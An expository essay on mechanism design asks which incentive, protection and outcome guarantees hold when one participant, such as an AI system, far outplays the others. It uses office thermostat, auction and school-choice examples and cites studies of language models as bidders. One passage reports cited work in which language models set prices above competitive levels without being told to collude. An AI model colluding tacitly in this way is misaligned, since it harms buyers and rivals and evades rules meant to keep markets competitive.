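# Which Mechanism Guarantees Survive Strategically Superior Participants

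## What a guarantee promises, and against whom

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people who have their own aims and know things the rule-writer does not. The rules may govern an auction, an election, a school-admission scheme or a payment network. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the problem in this form to papers that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1972 and 1973. Those papers also introduced the field's central term, incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible when participants do best by acting honestly. In *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, creator of the blockchain Ethereum (a blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator), describes a mechanism as "an algorithm plus incentives". It takes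 inputs from several people, infers something about what they value, and produces a decision they care about. By that description, private property and parliamentary elections are both mechanisms.

Mechanism designers prove their guarantees as theorems, for example that no bidder gains by lying, or that an honest voter cannot end up worse than some stated level. Classical proofs assume that every participant can reason without limit, which is unrealistic but makes the participants equals. The participants are no longer equals if one is strategically superior, meaning much better than the others at finding best responses, predicting what the others will do, computing, coordinating or finding flaws. Only some of the guarantees still hold in that case.

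### One thermostat, two rules

Ines, Tom and Ruth share an office with one thermostat, which runs from 15 to 25 degrees. Ines's ideal temperature is 18, Tom's is 21 and Ruth's is 23, and each wants the room as close to their own ideal as possible. Nobody else can check a person's ideal. Economists call this kind of private information a participant's type. Each person submits a number, and a rule turns the three numbers into a temperature. The permitted numbers and the rule together make up the mechanism. A strategy is a plan for what to submit, given what one knows.

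Suppose the rule takes the average. Honest reports give 20.7 degrees. Ruth can raise this to 21.3, which suits her better, by writing 25. Ines can answer by writing 15. Tom, who wants 21, now has to write 23 to get it. The process stops at 15, 23 and 25 because Ines cannot go lower, Ruth cannot go higher, and Tom has exactly what he wants. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own while the others keep theirs. But 23 is Tom's best report only because the others wrote 15 and 25. If they had been honest, he should have written 22, so to play well under the averaging rule he must know or guess what his colleagues will do.

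Now suppose the rule picks the median. Call the lower of the other two reports $a$ and the higher $b$. Tom's report can only move the outcome within the range from $a$ to $b$, and reporting honestly gets him the point in that range closest to his ideal. He would gain nothing by predicting the others' reports or spying on them. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy no matter what the other participants do. A mechanism in which truthful reporting is dominant is called dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), or strategy-proof. The best-known example is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

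For the symbols, let $U_i(s \mid t, r)$ be the payoff of participant $i$ when her true type is $t$, she reports $s$ and the others report $r$. The condition that Novikov gives then comes to

$$U_i(t \mid t, r)\;\ge\;U_i(s \mid t, r)\qquad\text{for every } i, t, s \text{ and } r.$$

The guarantee is that no false report gives a participant a higher payoff than the true one, whatever the others report. A weaker property, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires this only on average over the others' reports $r$. The average is weighted by a probability distribution over types, which the standard theory assumes all participants and the designer share (a common prior). Bayesian incentive compatibility also assumes that the others report truthfully.

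### The form of a guarantee

Every such result has the form *for all behaviour in class X, if conditions Y hold, property Z follows.* For the median rule, X is any pair of reports from the other two people. Y includes conditions that usually go unstated because they seem obvious: each person submits one number, each cares only about the distance from a single ideal, and whoever sorts the numbers announces the true median. Z is that honest reporting is best. Z is worded almost the same way in the Bayesian condition as in the dominant-strategy one, but X shrinks enormously, from everything the others might do to what they do on average if the prior is right.

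Z comes in three kinds, and the thermostat example illustrates all of them. An incentive guarantee promises that honest play is the participant's own best choice, as above. A protection guarantee promises that an honest participant ends no worse than a stated level, whatever others do. Under the median rule, an honest person's distance from her ideal never exceeds that of the nearer of the other two reports. The averaging rule lacks this guarantee, because Ines and a colleague can both write 18 and still sit at 20.3 degrees if the third person writes 25. An outcome guarantee concerns the overall result. If all three are honest, the median minimises total discomfort, at 5 degrees summed over the office.

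Some of these guarantees can hold while others fail. Suppose Tom misreads the scale and writes 16. The median drops to 18, and total discomfort rises to 8 degrees. Ruth still could not have done better than write 23, so the incentive guarantee holds. Her protection guarantee also holds, since the nearer of the other reports was 18, but she is five degrees from her ideal. Ines could gain nothing by changing her own report, yet the change in Tom's moved the temperature three degrees closer to her ideal. A persuasive participant in her position would therefore have a reason to influence Tom's report.

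An outcome guarantee may also hold in only some of a mechanism's equilibria. If all three write 15, the median is 15 and none of them can move it alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, though a bad one. Novikov makes the general point that strategy-proof rules, such as median schemes, may have untruthful equilibria with different outcomes. The theory therefore distinguishes partial implementation, where some equilibrium gives the intended result, from full implementation, where the equilibria give the intended results and no others. Soviet researchers who worked on the same problems from the late 1960s used two measures. One values a scheme at the solution best for the party in charge, assuming that indifferent subordinates will be benevolent. The other, which they called guaranteed efficiency, values it at the worst solution. Anyone expecting a superior participant should want to know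 the guaranteed efficiency, because such a participant may be good at steering a group towards a particular equilibrium.

### Five ways of being better

"Smarter than the others" is too broad to test a theorem against because it covers at least five advantages, which bear on different parts of X and Y.

One is finding better best responses, meaning the most profitable replies to what the others do. Tom's sum under the averaging rule is a trivial case. Harder cases arise in long relationships. Novikov describes models in which a principal, who sets plans and rewards, deals with an agent over many periods. In these models, an agent who looks further ahead than the principal can end up imposing future plans on the principal, which that literature calls the role-exchange effect. More foresight by the agent can also make the whole arrangement less efficient. The models are deterministic and stylised,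 but they show that a gap in planning ability can reverse who controls whom without anybody breaking a rule.

Predicting the others is a separate skill, since someone who calculates perfectly but has no idea what Ines will write still can't work out what to write herself. Auction theory shows how much this can matter. Under textbook assumptions, a first-price auction (the winner pays her own bid) and a second-price auction earn the seller the same on average. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, recount that when Hanming Fang and Morris let each bidder also see a noisy signal of the rival's valuation, this equality failed and the two formats could no longer even be ranked by expected revenue.

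An adversary may also have more computing power or new algorithms. Much of cryptography offers computational security, which lasts only while the adversary cannot feasibly solve a certain mathematical problem. Extra hardware erodes this security gradually, but a new algorithm can remove it suddenly.

Coordination among copies matters because many copies of a program can run with the same aims, while a mechanism may count each copy as a separate person. If Ruth can enter the thermostat vote under three names, the reports become 18, 21, 23, 23 and 23, and she gets her 23 degrees even though the rule is strategy-proof. Participants may also coordinate without planning to. Novikov cites work in which language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and he notes that the classical definitions of resistance to coalitions do not cover this.

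The last advantage is finding flaws. Theorems about the thermostat cover only entries from 15 to 25. If the software also accepts 4,000, or crashes on a blank entry and keeps yesterday's setting, a participant who discovers this has a move the model leaves out.

People disagree about how large such leads might become. Buterin described three cases for AI systems on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If all of them improve exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. If progress comes in a single jump, whoever makes it first may end up far ahead of everyone else. Conditions such as "no participant controls most of the computing power" look safe in the first case but not in the third.

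A stronger player isn't a problem for every theorem, because she fits the rationality assumption better than the people for whom the designer wrote the rules often do. Strategy-proofness does not ensure that participants will work out their dominant strategy and use it, as Novikov notes in discussing the work of the economist Shengwu Li, but a superior participant will do both. The assumptions that fail are those about the other participants. If a skilled Ruth is under the averaging rule with two colleagues, Ines and Tom, who simply tell the truth, the room settles at 21.3 degrees instead of the equilibrium's 21. The equilibrium prediction fails because Ruth is the only one of the three who plays as the theory says she should.

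The same thing happens with learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) examines the common practice of training a program as if the other players were part of a fixed environment. This practice is correct while the other players' behaviour stays fixed, but fails when they are learning too.

### Wilson's doctrine and credible neutrality

Economists worried about fragile conditions long before anyone had AI participants in mind. Robert Wilson later shared a Nobel prize for auction theory, and in his Nobel lecture Wilson (2024) explains that he relied on game theory because it lets an analyst specify who knows what, and when. In a 1987 chapter, *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, he praised game theory as a way to work out the consequences of trading rules that really are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows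 them, and so on). But he criticized it for assuming that other things are common knowledge too, such as one trader's probability estimate of another's preferences. He wrote, "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

This became known as the Wilson doctrine. It also appealed to practitioners because, as Bergemann and Morris observe, mechanisms that are optimal on paper often prove too complicated to use, or too sensitive to details that no designer will know. Hurwicz had earlier asked for much the same thing under the name "non-parametric" mechanisms, and Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin later did so under the name "detail-free" auctions.

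Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, formalised the slogan by asking which rules work for every possible structure of beliefs. They proved that, in a broad class of settings, these are the rules that make honesty an ex post equilibrium, meaning that nobody would change strategy even after learning everyone's private information. When each person's payoff depends only on her own information, this is the same as the dominant-strategy condition, so requiring that a mechanism not depend on beliefs leads back to rules like the median. Other work does without probabilities and judges a mechanism by its worst case; Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, surveys it as a complement to the older approach. More recently, *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) characterises when an efficient robust mechanism exists on a network.

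Wilson was criticizing analysts who assume too much, and was not writing about participants who outclass the rest. But the two problems overlap a good deal, because one such assumption is that players share accurate beliefs about one another, and an unusually good predictor does not share the others' beliefs.

Buterin's 2020 essay starts from the people who run mechanisms. He calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes this test, but "Bob gets 1000 coins" because Bob wrote good code does not. (ETH is Ethereum's currency, and miners add blocks of transactions to the ledger.) He gives four rules: write no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism, publish the code and let anyone verify its execution, keep the mechanism simple, and change it rarely. Simplicity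 matters because someone who can tune fifty interacting parameters can get almost any result, while one or two parameters leave little room to hide a favour. Participants must also be able to see that everyone else sees the fairness, or they will expect others to leave. This again requires common knowledge, but only of the rules, which is the one kind Wilson accepted.

Credible neutrality restrains a mechanism's designers and operators but does much less to restrain a superior participant. Buterin concedes that neutrality is never total and that block rewards favour people with access to hardware and cheap electricity. A rule that names nobody still gives the largest rewards to the participants who play best. Buterin also adds efficacy as a second principle, because a perfectly neutral mechanism can still be terrible.

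His later programme, defensive acceleration, grew out of his late-2023 essay "My techno-optimism" and aims to speed up protective technologies. He told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously both the fear that AI kills everyone and the fear that it produces a totalitarian world government. The obvious remedy for the first is to put all the power into one strong organisation, but that raises the risk of the second. This counts against any mechanism guarantee that depends on trusting whoever is in charge.

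### Five questions to put to a guarantee

The advantages match the conditions closely enough to allow a short examination, starting with the written rules and ending with the machine that executes them.

1. Is honest play best whatever the others do? If it is, better prediction and cleverer replies gain a participant nothing within the rules, as Tom found with the median.
2. Does the promise need equilibrium play or shared beliefs? Then it depends on how well the weaker participants play and on what they believe, and a superior one may profit from their mistakes.
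3. Does it need separate participants and an honest operator? Ruth's three names defeat the median rule, and so does a colleague who collects the slips and announces whatever number he prefers.
4. Does it need a problem to stay hard? If so, the promise has an expiry date that nobody knows, and it is worth asking what happens to past transactions on the day it arrives.
5. Does the running system match the proved one? A proof concerns a specification, the formal statement of what the system must do. The office has a program, a wall unit and perhaps a window that opens.

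A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. The median rule passes the first without reservation, but it can still fail if participants use false names, the operator is dishonest or the software is faulty.

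## When honest play is best whatever the others do

Under the median rule, Tom could ignore his colleagues because he could do no better than report honestly, whatever they wrote. Designers can get the same property in many more settings if the mechanism can also charge people money.

Such a mechanism has two parts. An outcome rule $k$ picks an outcome from everyone's reports, and a charge $c_i$ fixes what participant $i$ pays. Her true valuation $v_i$ gives the amount that each possible outcome is worth to her, and her payoff is the value of the chosen outcome minus the charge. Let $w_i$ be any report she might make instead, and $w_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. With the charges written out, the DSIC condition becomes

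$$v_i\big(k(v_i,w_{-i})\big)-c_i(v_i,w_{-i})\;\ge\;v_i\big(k(w_i,w_{-i})\big)-c_i(w_i,w_{-i})$$

again for every participant, valuation, alternative report and set of reports by the others. Those other reports may come from confused people or from a program that has predicted everybody perfectly, and the inequality must hold either way.

### From the second-price auction to VCG

Suppose the office sells a parking space by a sealed-bid Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Ines values the space at $v$, and the highest other bid is $m$.

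If $v$ is above $m$, an honest bid wins and leaves her with $v-m$. Any other bid above $m$ wins at the same price, and any bid below $m$ loses her that surplus. If $v$ is below $m$, an honest bid loses and she ends at zero. Any other bid below $m$ does the same, while a bid above $m$ wins her a space for more than it is worth to her. If $v$ equals $m$, she ends at zero whatever she bids. So however the others arrived at $m$, no bid leaves her better off than $v$. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price, which somebody else's bid sets.

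William Vickrey published this auction in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves had extended the idea to much more general decisions by 1973. Economists call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. The operator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each participant for the harm that her presence does to the others:

$$c_i(w)=\max_{o}\sum_{j\neq i}w_j(o)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\big(k(w)\big).$$

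The first sum is the most value the others could get without her, and the second is what they get when she takes part. For example, suppose there are two identical parking spaces. X has a van, needs both spaces and values the pair at 10, while Y values one space at 9 and Z values one at 8. The best allocation gives one space each to Y and Z, for a total value of 17. Without Y, the others could have had 10, because X would take both spaces. With Y, they get only Z's 8, so Y pays 2. By the same calculation, Z pays 10 minus 9, which is 1.

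Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give the short proof that honesty is dominant. Subtract the charge from a participant's value and her payoff becomes

$$\Big[v_i\big(k(w)\big)+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\big(k(w)\big)\Big]-\max_{o}\sum_{j\neq i}w_j(o).$$

She cannot affect the last term. The bracket is total value, counting her true valuation and the others' reports. If she reports truthfully, the operator maximises exactly this total, so she can do no better. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, 2002) shows that, with this form of the charge, a truthful bidder in an auction also never ends up with a negative payoff. The mechanism therefore gives her a protection guarantee as well as an incentive guarantee, but it protects only the payoff she would have had by not taking part.

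### A rival who knows what you would pay

A superior rival can push an honest participant down to that level. Suppose Ines values a single space at 10 and Ruth values it at 6. If both are honest, Ines wins, pays 6 and keeps a surplus of 4. If Ruth has instead worked out Ines's value and bids 9.99, Ines still wins, but she pays 9.99 and keeps a surplus of 0.01.

The higher bid costs Ruth nothing as long as her prediction is right, because her payoff is zero in both cases. If Ines's value were 9.50, Ruth would win at that price and lose 3.50, so this sort of spite would be risky for an ordinary rival but not for a very good predictor. Ines has no better bid, because she loses the space if she bids below 9.99, and bidding higher doesn't change the price.

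Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, counts it among the advantages of dominant strategies that they prevent wasteful espionage, since spying on other players brings no strategic advantage. That is right for a bidder who cares only about what she gets and what she pays. Ruth may have other reasons to spy, for example if she competes with Ines elsewhere and gains when Ines has less to spend. Her spite breaks the assumption behind her own incentive guarantee, because a bid of 6 is no longer best for her. Ines's guarantee depends only on Ines's preferences, and it holds. (The seller has a plainer motive to plant such a bid, and several losing bidders can defeat VCG by colluding; both problems belong with identity and the operator, further on.)

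### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Dominant strategies are much harder to obtain without money. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the central result. Suppose a rule chooses a single outcome from everyone's ranking of the options, without using chance. Suppose also that at least three outcomes can occur and people may hold any ranking. If honest ranking is a dominant strategy for everyone, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes.

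More elaborate procedures do not help. If a procedure gives everyone a dominant strategy, the operator could instead ask people for their rankings and play those strategies for them. Ranking honestly would then be best for each person whatever the others do, and the outcomes would be the same. Economists call this argument the revelation principle.

Three people in an office vote on a wall colour. The colour with the most votes wins, and in a three-way tie Ines's choice wins because she has worked there longest. Ines wants white. Tom prefers blue, then green, then white, and Ruth prefers green, then blue, then white. If everyone votes honestly, the result is white, which Tom and Ruth both like least. If only Tom switches, to green, he gets his second choice. If only Ruth switches, to blue, Tom gets his first choice. If they both switch, the votes split again and white wins. Tom's best vote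 depends on Ruth's, so whichever of them predicts the other better has the advantage.

The theorem does not apply to a mechanism that violates any one of its conditions. The thermostat's median rule avoids it because each person has one ideal temperature and likes others less the further they are from it, which excludes most rankings. A majority vote between two colours avoids it because there are only two outcomes. Drawing one ballot from a hat makes honesty dominant without a permanent dictator, though the winner may be a colour that only one person likes. VCG avoids the theorem by using money, which participants value in a known way. However, Nisan and Ronen cite a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts, which shows that VCG and its weighted variants are the only truthful mechanisms when valuations are unrestricted. Making honesty dominant also has drawbacks even with money, and the next section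 describes them for trade between one buyer and one seller.

The theorem shows that somebody can sometimes gain by lying, but not how hard it is to find a lie that works. Some researchers have therefore looked for rules that are computationally hard to manipulate. Nisan and Ronen object that, as far as they know, such hardness holds only in the worst case, and typical manipulations may be easy to compute. Computational hardness is also a weak defence against a participant chosen for her computing ability.

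### When the operator only approximates

VCG requires the operator to find the best outcome exactly. In an auction where people bid on bundles of items, that problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Operators are tempted to use a faster method that usually comes close, without changing the payment formula.

In the example with two parking spaces, the operator might serve the highest bid first, then the next highest that still fits. If everyone bids honestly, X's bid of 10 wins both spaces and Y gets nothing. But if Y bids 11, Y is served first, X can no longer get both spaces, and Z takes the other one. Under the same greedy rule, the others would get a value of 10 without Y (X's) and get 8 with Y (Z's), so Y pays the difference of 2 for a space worth 9 and gains 7.

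Y's gain of 7 equals the rise in total value, from 10 to 17, because VCG payments tie each person's payoff to the total. As Nisan and Ronen point out, a participant in such a mechanism lies only to help the algorithm find something better. But if Z had bid $z$, Y's gain would have been $9-(10-z)$, or $z-1$, and Y would have lost money whenever $z$ was below 1. The lie therefore takes skill, because Y needs to know what Z will do, which a dominant strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

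Honest X fares worse. When X takes both spaces, which it values at 10, the formula charges it 17, the value Y and Z would otherwise have received. The protection guarantee therefore fails along with the incentive guarantee. Lehmann and colleagues found the same problem with a more sensible greedy rule, which ranks bids by price per item. In their example, a truthful bidder pays 11 for an item worth 10 to her and would have done better to bid nothing.

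Nisan and Ronen prove that almost no approximation, however clever, avoids this problem. If an approximate mechanism with VCG payments is truthful for combinatorial auctions, its algorithm must in effect optimise perfectly over some restricted set of allocations. They call an auction reasonable if an item that only one person wants always goes to that person, and they show that no truthful VCG-based mechanism is reasonable unless it optimises exactly. For a family of cost-minimisation problems, such as choosing the cheapest links to carry a broadcast, the truthful but inexact mechanisms can be arbitrarily far from the best solution. They leave open whether the auction results hold for bounded valuations or randomised algorithms.

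There are repairs, but each has a drawback. An operator can limit the possible allocations and choose the best of those that remain, for instance by selling both parking spaces only as a pair. X then wins and pays 9, and nobody gains by lying, but the office gets a value of 10 when 17 was possible. Lehmann and colleagues instead keep the greedy rule and change the payment, so that a winner pays the lowest bid with which she would still have won. Their best version ranks bids by the amount bid divided by the square root of the number of items. With $k$ items, the optimal allocation is worth at most $\sqrt{k}$ times what this version achieves, and they show that a fast algorithm can guarantee little better. In the parking example, it happens to pick Y and Z. But the guarantee covers only single-minded bidders, who want one particular bundle and nothing else.

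Nisan and Ronen propose a "second chance" mechanism, in which participants report their valuations and may add an appeal suggesting other inputs for the algorithm to try. Y could report 9 honestly and ask the operator to see what happens at 11. The argument for honesty is that anyone who knows of a profitable lie does better to submit it as an appeal, where the mechanism checks whether it helps. This guarantee is weaker than dominance because it depends on which lies a participant knows about.

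### Who gained under the Boston mechanism

School choice is the clearest example of what happens to honest people when honesty isn't a dominant strategy. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first considers only the children who ranked it first, and its admissions are final. Children who are rejected then compete for whatever seats are left at their second choices. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) explains that rejection hurts a child's chances elsewhere because other schools fill their seats while the child's first application is failing.

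Three schools have one seat each. Adam, Bea and Carl all prefer North, then East, then West. Bea has the highest priority at North, and Adam has higher priority than Carl at East. If all three families rank honestly, Bea gets North, Adam gets East and Carl gets West. But Carl's parents know how the system works, so they rank East first. Carl then gets East's only seat in the first round. Adam, rejected at North, goes to West, even though he had higher priority than Carl at East. Adam's parents could have prevented this by ranking East first, if they had known.

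Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez studied this mixture of sincere and sophisticated families in 2008, and Li cites them for the point that school-choice mechanisms without dominant strategies may harm parents who do not strategize well. Here, the sophisticated family gains a seat by strategizing, which leaves the sincere family worse off.

The trick no longer works under student-proposing deferred acceptance. Schools hold applicants provisionally and may drop them when someone with higher priority applies later. If Carl's parents rank East first, East holds him until North rejects Adam and Adam applies to East. East then rejects Carl, who ends up at West as before. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students, but not for schools. Zhu and colleagues report that when Boston's public schools replaced the old mechanism, a key argument was that being rejected by one school would not hurt a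 student's chances at the others.

### People who do not see that honesty is safe

A dominant strategy protects participants only if they recognise it, so replacing the mechanism is not enough. The American residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals, uses a form of deferred acceptance. Zhu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Alex Rees-Jones, who found that a nontrivial fraction of applicants submitted rankings inconsistent with their preferences, despite high stakes and a well-known mechanism.

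Laboratory auctions give more precise figures, because the experimenter assigns each bidder a value and can see every error. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects the published human results. In second-price auctions run by John Kagel and Dan Levin in 1993, 67 per cent of bids were above value, 27 per cent at value and 6 per cent below. In Li's experiment, about half of the sealed bids followed the dominant strategy and about 40 per cent were too high.

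Li's explanation concerns a kind of reasoning that people find hard. Someone who values an item at 10 and considers bidding 11 can see that 11 might win at a good price and that 10 might lose. To see that 11 is never better, she must compare the two bids while holding her rivals' bids fixed, and repeat this for every possible set of rival bids. An ascending clock auction removes the need for this reasoning. As the price rises, she decides at each step whether to stay in or leave. While the price is below 10, the most she can gain by leaving is zero, and the least she can gain by staying, with a plan to leave at 10, is also zero.

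Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a player could first deviate from it, the best possible outcome of deviating is no better than the worst possible outcome of following it. A mechanism in which everyone has such a strategy is obviously strategy-proof (OSP). Li proves that these are exactly the dominant strategies that a person can recognise without case-by-case reasoning. He also tested three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory. The two mechanisms in each pair turn preferences into outcomes in the same way, but only one is OSP. In all three pairs, subjects played the dominant strategy significantly more often under the OSP mechanism, and the gap persisted after five rounds with feedback.

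Whether obviousness causes the better bidding in clock auctions is less clear. Zhu and colleagues summarise a 2022 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch that tested the clock's features separately. Seeing the clock and learning when rivals drop out both improved bidding, but the live decisions required by the theory added no significant improvement. If live decisions are unnecessary, that would help designers, because many rules have no obviously strategy-proof (OSP) version. Li shows that none exists for top trading cycles, a standard method of exchanging houses or school places, with three or more participants. Deferred acceptance has one only under special school priorities.

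A strategically superior participant can see that she should bid her value without the help of a clock auction. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, she does so while others make mistakes, and the effect on her depends on the direction of those mistakes. Suppose she values the item at 10 and the runner-up values it at 8. If the runner-up bids 6, she saves 2. If the runner-up bids 9.50, she pays 1.50 more than she would have against an honest rival. If the runner-up bids 11, the runner-up wins, pays 10 and loses 2, and she misses out on the surplus of 2 she would have had. Human bidders mostly bid too high, so their mistakes tend to cost everyone but the seller money.

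### Language models as bidders

With language models, researchers can test participants of very different skill in the same auction. Shah and colleagues told five models to maximise expected profit in sealed-bid and clock auctions, usually with three bidders, and measured how far their bids were from the theoretical ones. The percentages below give the average error relative to the average theoretical bid. The human figures are reconstructions from published statistics. In the last column, the item has the same unknown value for every bidder, and each sees only a noisy signal of it. The human figure in that column is based on profits, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

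| Bidder | Second-price, private values | First-price, private values | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.65% | 24.76% | 18.23% |
| GPT-4o | 8.69% | 27.55% | 40.60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.72% | 24.09% | 27.19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.01% | 27.05% | 30.89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.20% | 0.08% | 14.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.89% | 38.16% | 32.27% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before it answers, bids almost exactly as theory prescribes when values are private. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly bid too low in the second-price auction, whereas people tend to bid too high, so a truthful bidder who won against these models would pay less than if they bid truthfully. Shah and colleagues did not measure this discount because they ran each model only against copies of itself.

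*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It compares two Llama models under one strategy-proof mechanism, with 30 runs each. The winning bid was truthful in all of Llama 4 Scout's runs but in only one of the smaller Llama 3.1's, yet the item went to the right bidder in all 60 runs. The sample is small, and an error in the code that read the bids at first made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was.

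Zhu and colleagues studied why models miss the dominant strategy and what helps them find it. They chose four older models because these still make mistakes, and gave three bidders private values between 0 and 49 dollars. In sealed-bid auctions, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid an average of 0.50 dollars below value and Gemma 3 27B bid 5.30 below. In ascending-clock auctions, these shortfalls shrank to 0.10 and 0.30 dollars respectively. The models' most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a margin, which makes sense only when the winner pays her own bid. GPT-4o stated such a plan about as often in second-price auctions (68 per cent) as in first-price auctions (66 per cent).

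A short explanation reduced the shortfall in sealed bids about half as much as the clock did. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win but does not affect the price cut the average shortfall across the four models from 2.67 to 1.53 dollars, against about 0.50 on the clock. The average error in either direction fell from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars, although the evidence is borderline after correcting for the twenty prompts tested. In deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order, and a reminder that rejections only redirect an application cut this to 0.2 per cent. Prompting the models to think about what the other bidders would do raised the bidding error from 3.16 to 3.93 dollars. The models' stated plans were a poor guide to these effects, and none of the 600 plans written after the helpful explanation repeated why honesty is safe.

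Newer models had almost nothing left to improve, with an average error of 0.03 dollars across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But for some of them, competence depended on wording. Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule, without changing it, to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact truthfulness to an average error of 8.70 dollars, largely because it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and then used it in a second-price one. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Whoever writes the description of a mechanism can therefore influence even a strong participant without changing the rules.

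### How to check a claim of strategy-proofness

A claim that a mechanism is strategy-proof can be wrong from the start. Li notes that Google's advertising materials once appeared to imply that its auction for advertising positions, the generalized second-price auction, was strategy-proof. Each winner in that auction pays the next-highest bid for each click. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second 80, a click is worth 10 to an advertiser, and her two rivals bid 8 and 1. An honest bid of 10 wins the top position at 8 per click and earns her 200. A bid of 5 wins the second position at 1 per click and earns her 720. The auction shares the "second-price" name with Vickrey's auction but not its strategy-proofness, so the first thing to ask for is the proof, or at least the exact payment formula.

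The guarantee also depends on whether the actual participants have the preferences the proof assumes. The Vickrey argument assumes that a bidder knows what the item is worth to her and cares only about winning it and what she pays. If the value depends on facts that other bidders know, as with an oil field, no honest bid is safe whatever the others do, and better-informed rivals profit. GPT-5-mini's error in the second-price auction rises from 0.20 to 14.80 per cent when the value is common. Similarly, the median rule's guarantee requires each person to have a single ideal, and the guarantee for single-minded bidders requires them to want only one bundle.

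An auditor can test the optimisation by checking which algorithm chooses the outcome and whether it is exact at the sizes that occur in practice. If it only approximates, the auditor can check whether the payments simply apply the VCG formula to its output. The auditor can also take a set of past bids, change one at a time, rerun the allocation and payments, and see whether that bidder would have gained. A single gain disproves the claim that honest play is best, but a failed search proves little, since a superior participant may search longer. A charge above the winner's own bid, like the 17 that X had to pay, is an immediate sign of trouble.

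Payments need enforcement because having to pay $m$ stops people from bidding above their value. If winners can back out once they see the price, Ruth can bid a million for the parking space, win and decline to pay. Ines then loses the surplus of 4 that an honest auction would have given her, and Ruth risks nothing if she misjudges Ines's value. Deposits or prepayment restore enforcement, but they exclude participants who are short of cash.

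Finally, it matters whether the participants will meet again. Li's definition assumes that the mechanism covers the entire interaction, so that a loser cannot afterwards "throw a brick through agent 1's window", and he observes that moves after the end often destroy dominance. Repetition gives the operator such a move too. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, study a designer who does not know how private values are distributed and learns about them from the reports. With dominant strategies, participants don't have to guess about one another, but their truthful reports reveal the whole distribution to the designer and may give her a reason to change the rules. A seller who learns on Monday that Ines would pay 10 can set a minimum price of 9.99 on Tuesday. If Ines expects that, bidding 10 on Monday is no longer her best strategy over the two days, even though each auction is strategy-proof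 on its own. The seller can remove the problem by committing in advance not to use past bids, or by discarding them, if the bidders can verify that she has done so.

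## When the guarantee needs equilibrium play or shared beliefs

Where no acceptable rule makes honesty dominant, designers often settle for Bayesian incentive compatibility. With $U_i(s \mid t, r)$ again standing for the payoff of a participant of type $t$ who reports $s$ while the others report $r$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[U_i(t\mid t,r)\,\big|\,t\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[U_i(s\mid t,r)\,\big|\,t\big]\qquad\text{for every } i, t \text{ and } s.$$

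Here $r$ stands for the others' true types, and the average uses the common prior, updated on what the participant knows about herself.

### Bidding against someone who foresees the bid

Ines and Ruth bid for one parking space. Each woman's value for it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other's, and both know this. The higher bidder wins and pays her bid.

If Ruth bids half her value, a bid of $b$ from Ines (up to ½) wins with probability $2b$. If Ines has value $v$, her expected profit is $2b(v-b)$, which is largest at $b=v/2$. The same reasoning applies to Ruth, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their values. A bidder with value $v$ then has an expected profit of $v^2/2$, which averages 1/6 over all values. The operator could instead ask for values and halve them on the bidders' behalf, which would make honest reporting Bayesian incentive compatible.

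Now suppose Ruth can foresee Ines's bid, and bids slightly more whenever the space is worth that much to her. If Ines's value is $v$, she wins only when Ruth's value is below $v/2$, so Ines's expected gain is $v^2/4$, which averages 1/12. Ruth's expected gain is $(1-v/2)^2/2$, which averages 7/24.

| Auction | Ines | Ruth | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, equilibrium | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
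| First-price, Ruth foresees Ines's bid | 1/12 | 7/24 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Second-price, honest bids, with or without foresight | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

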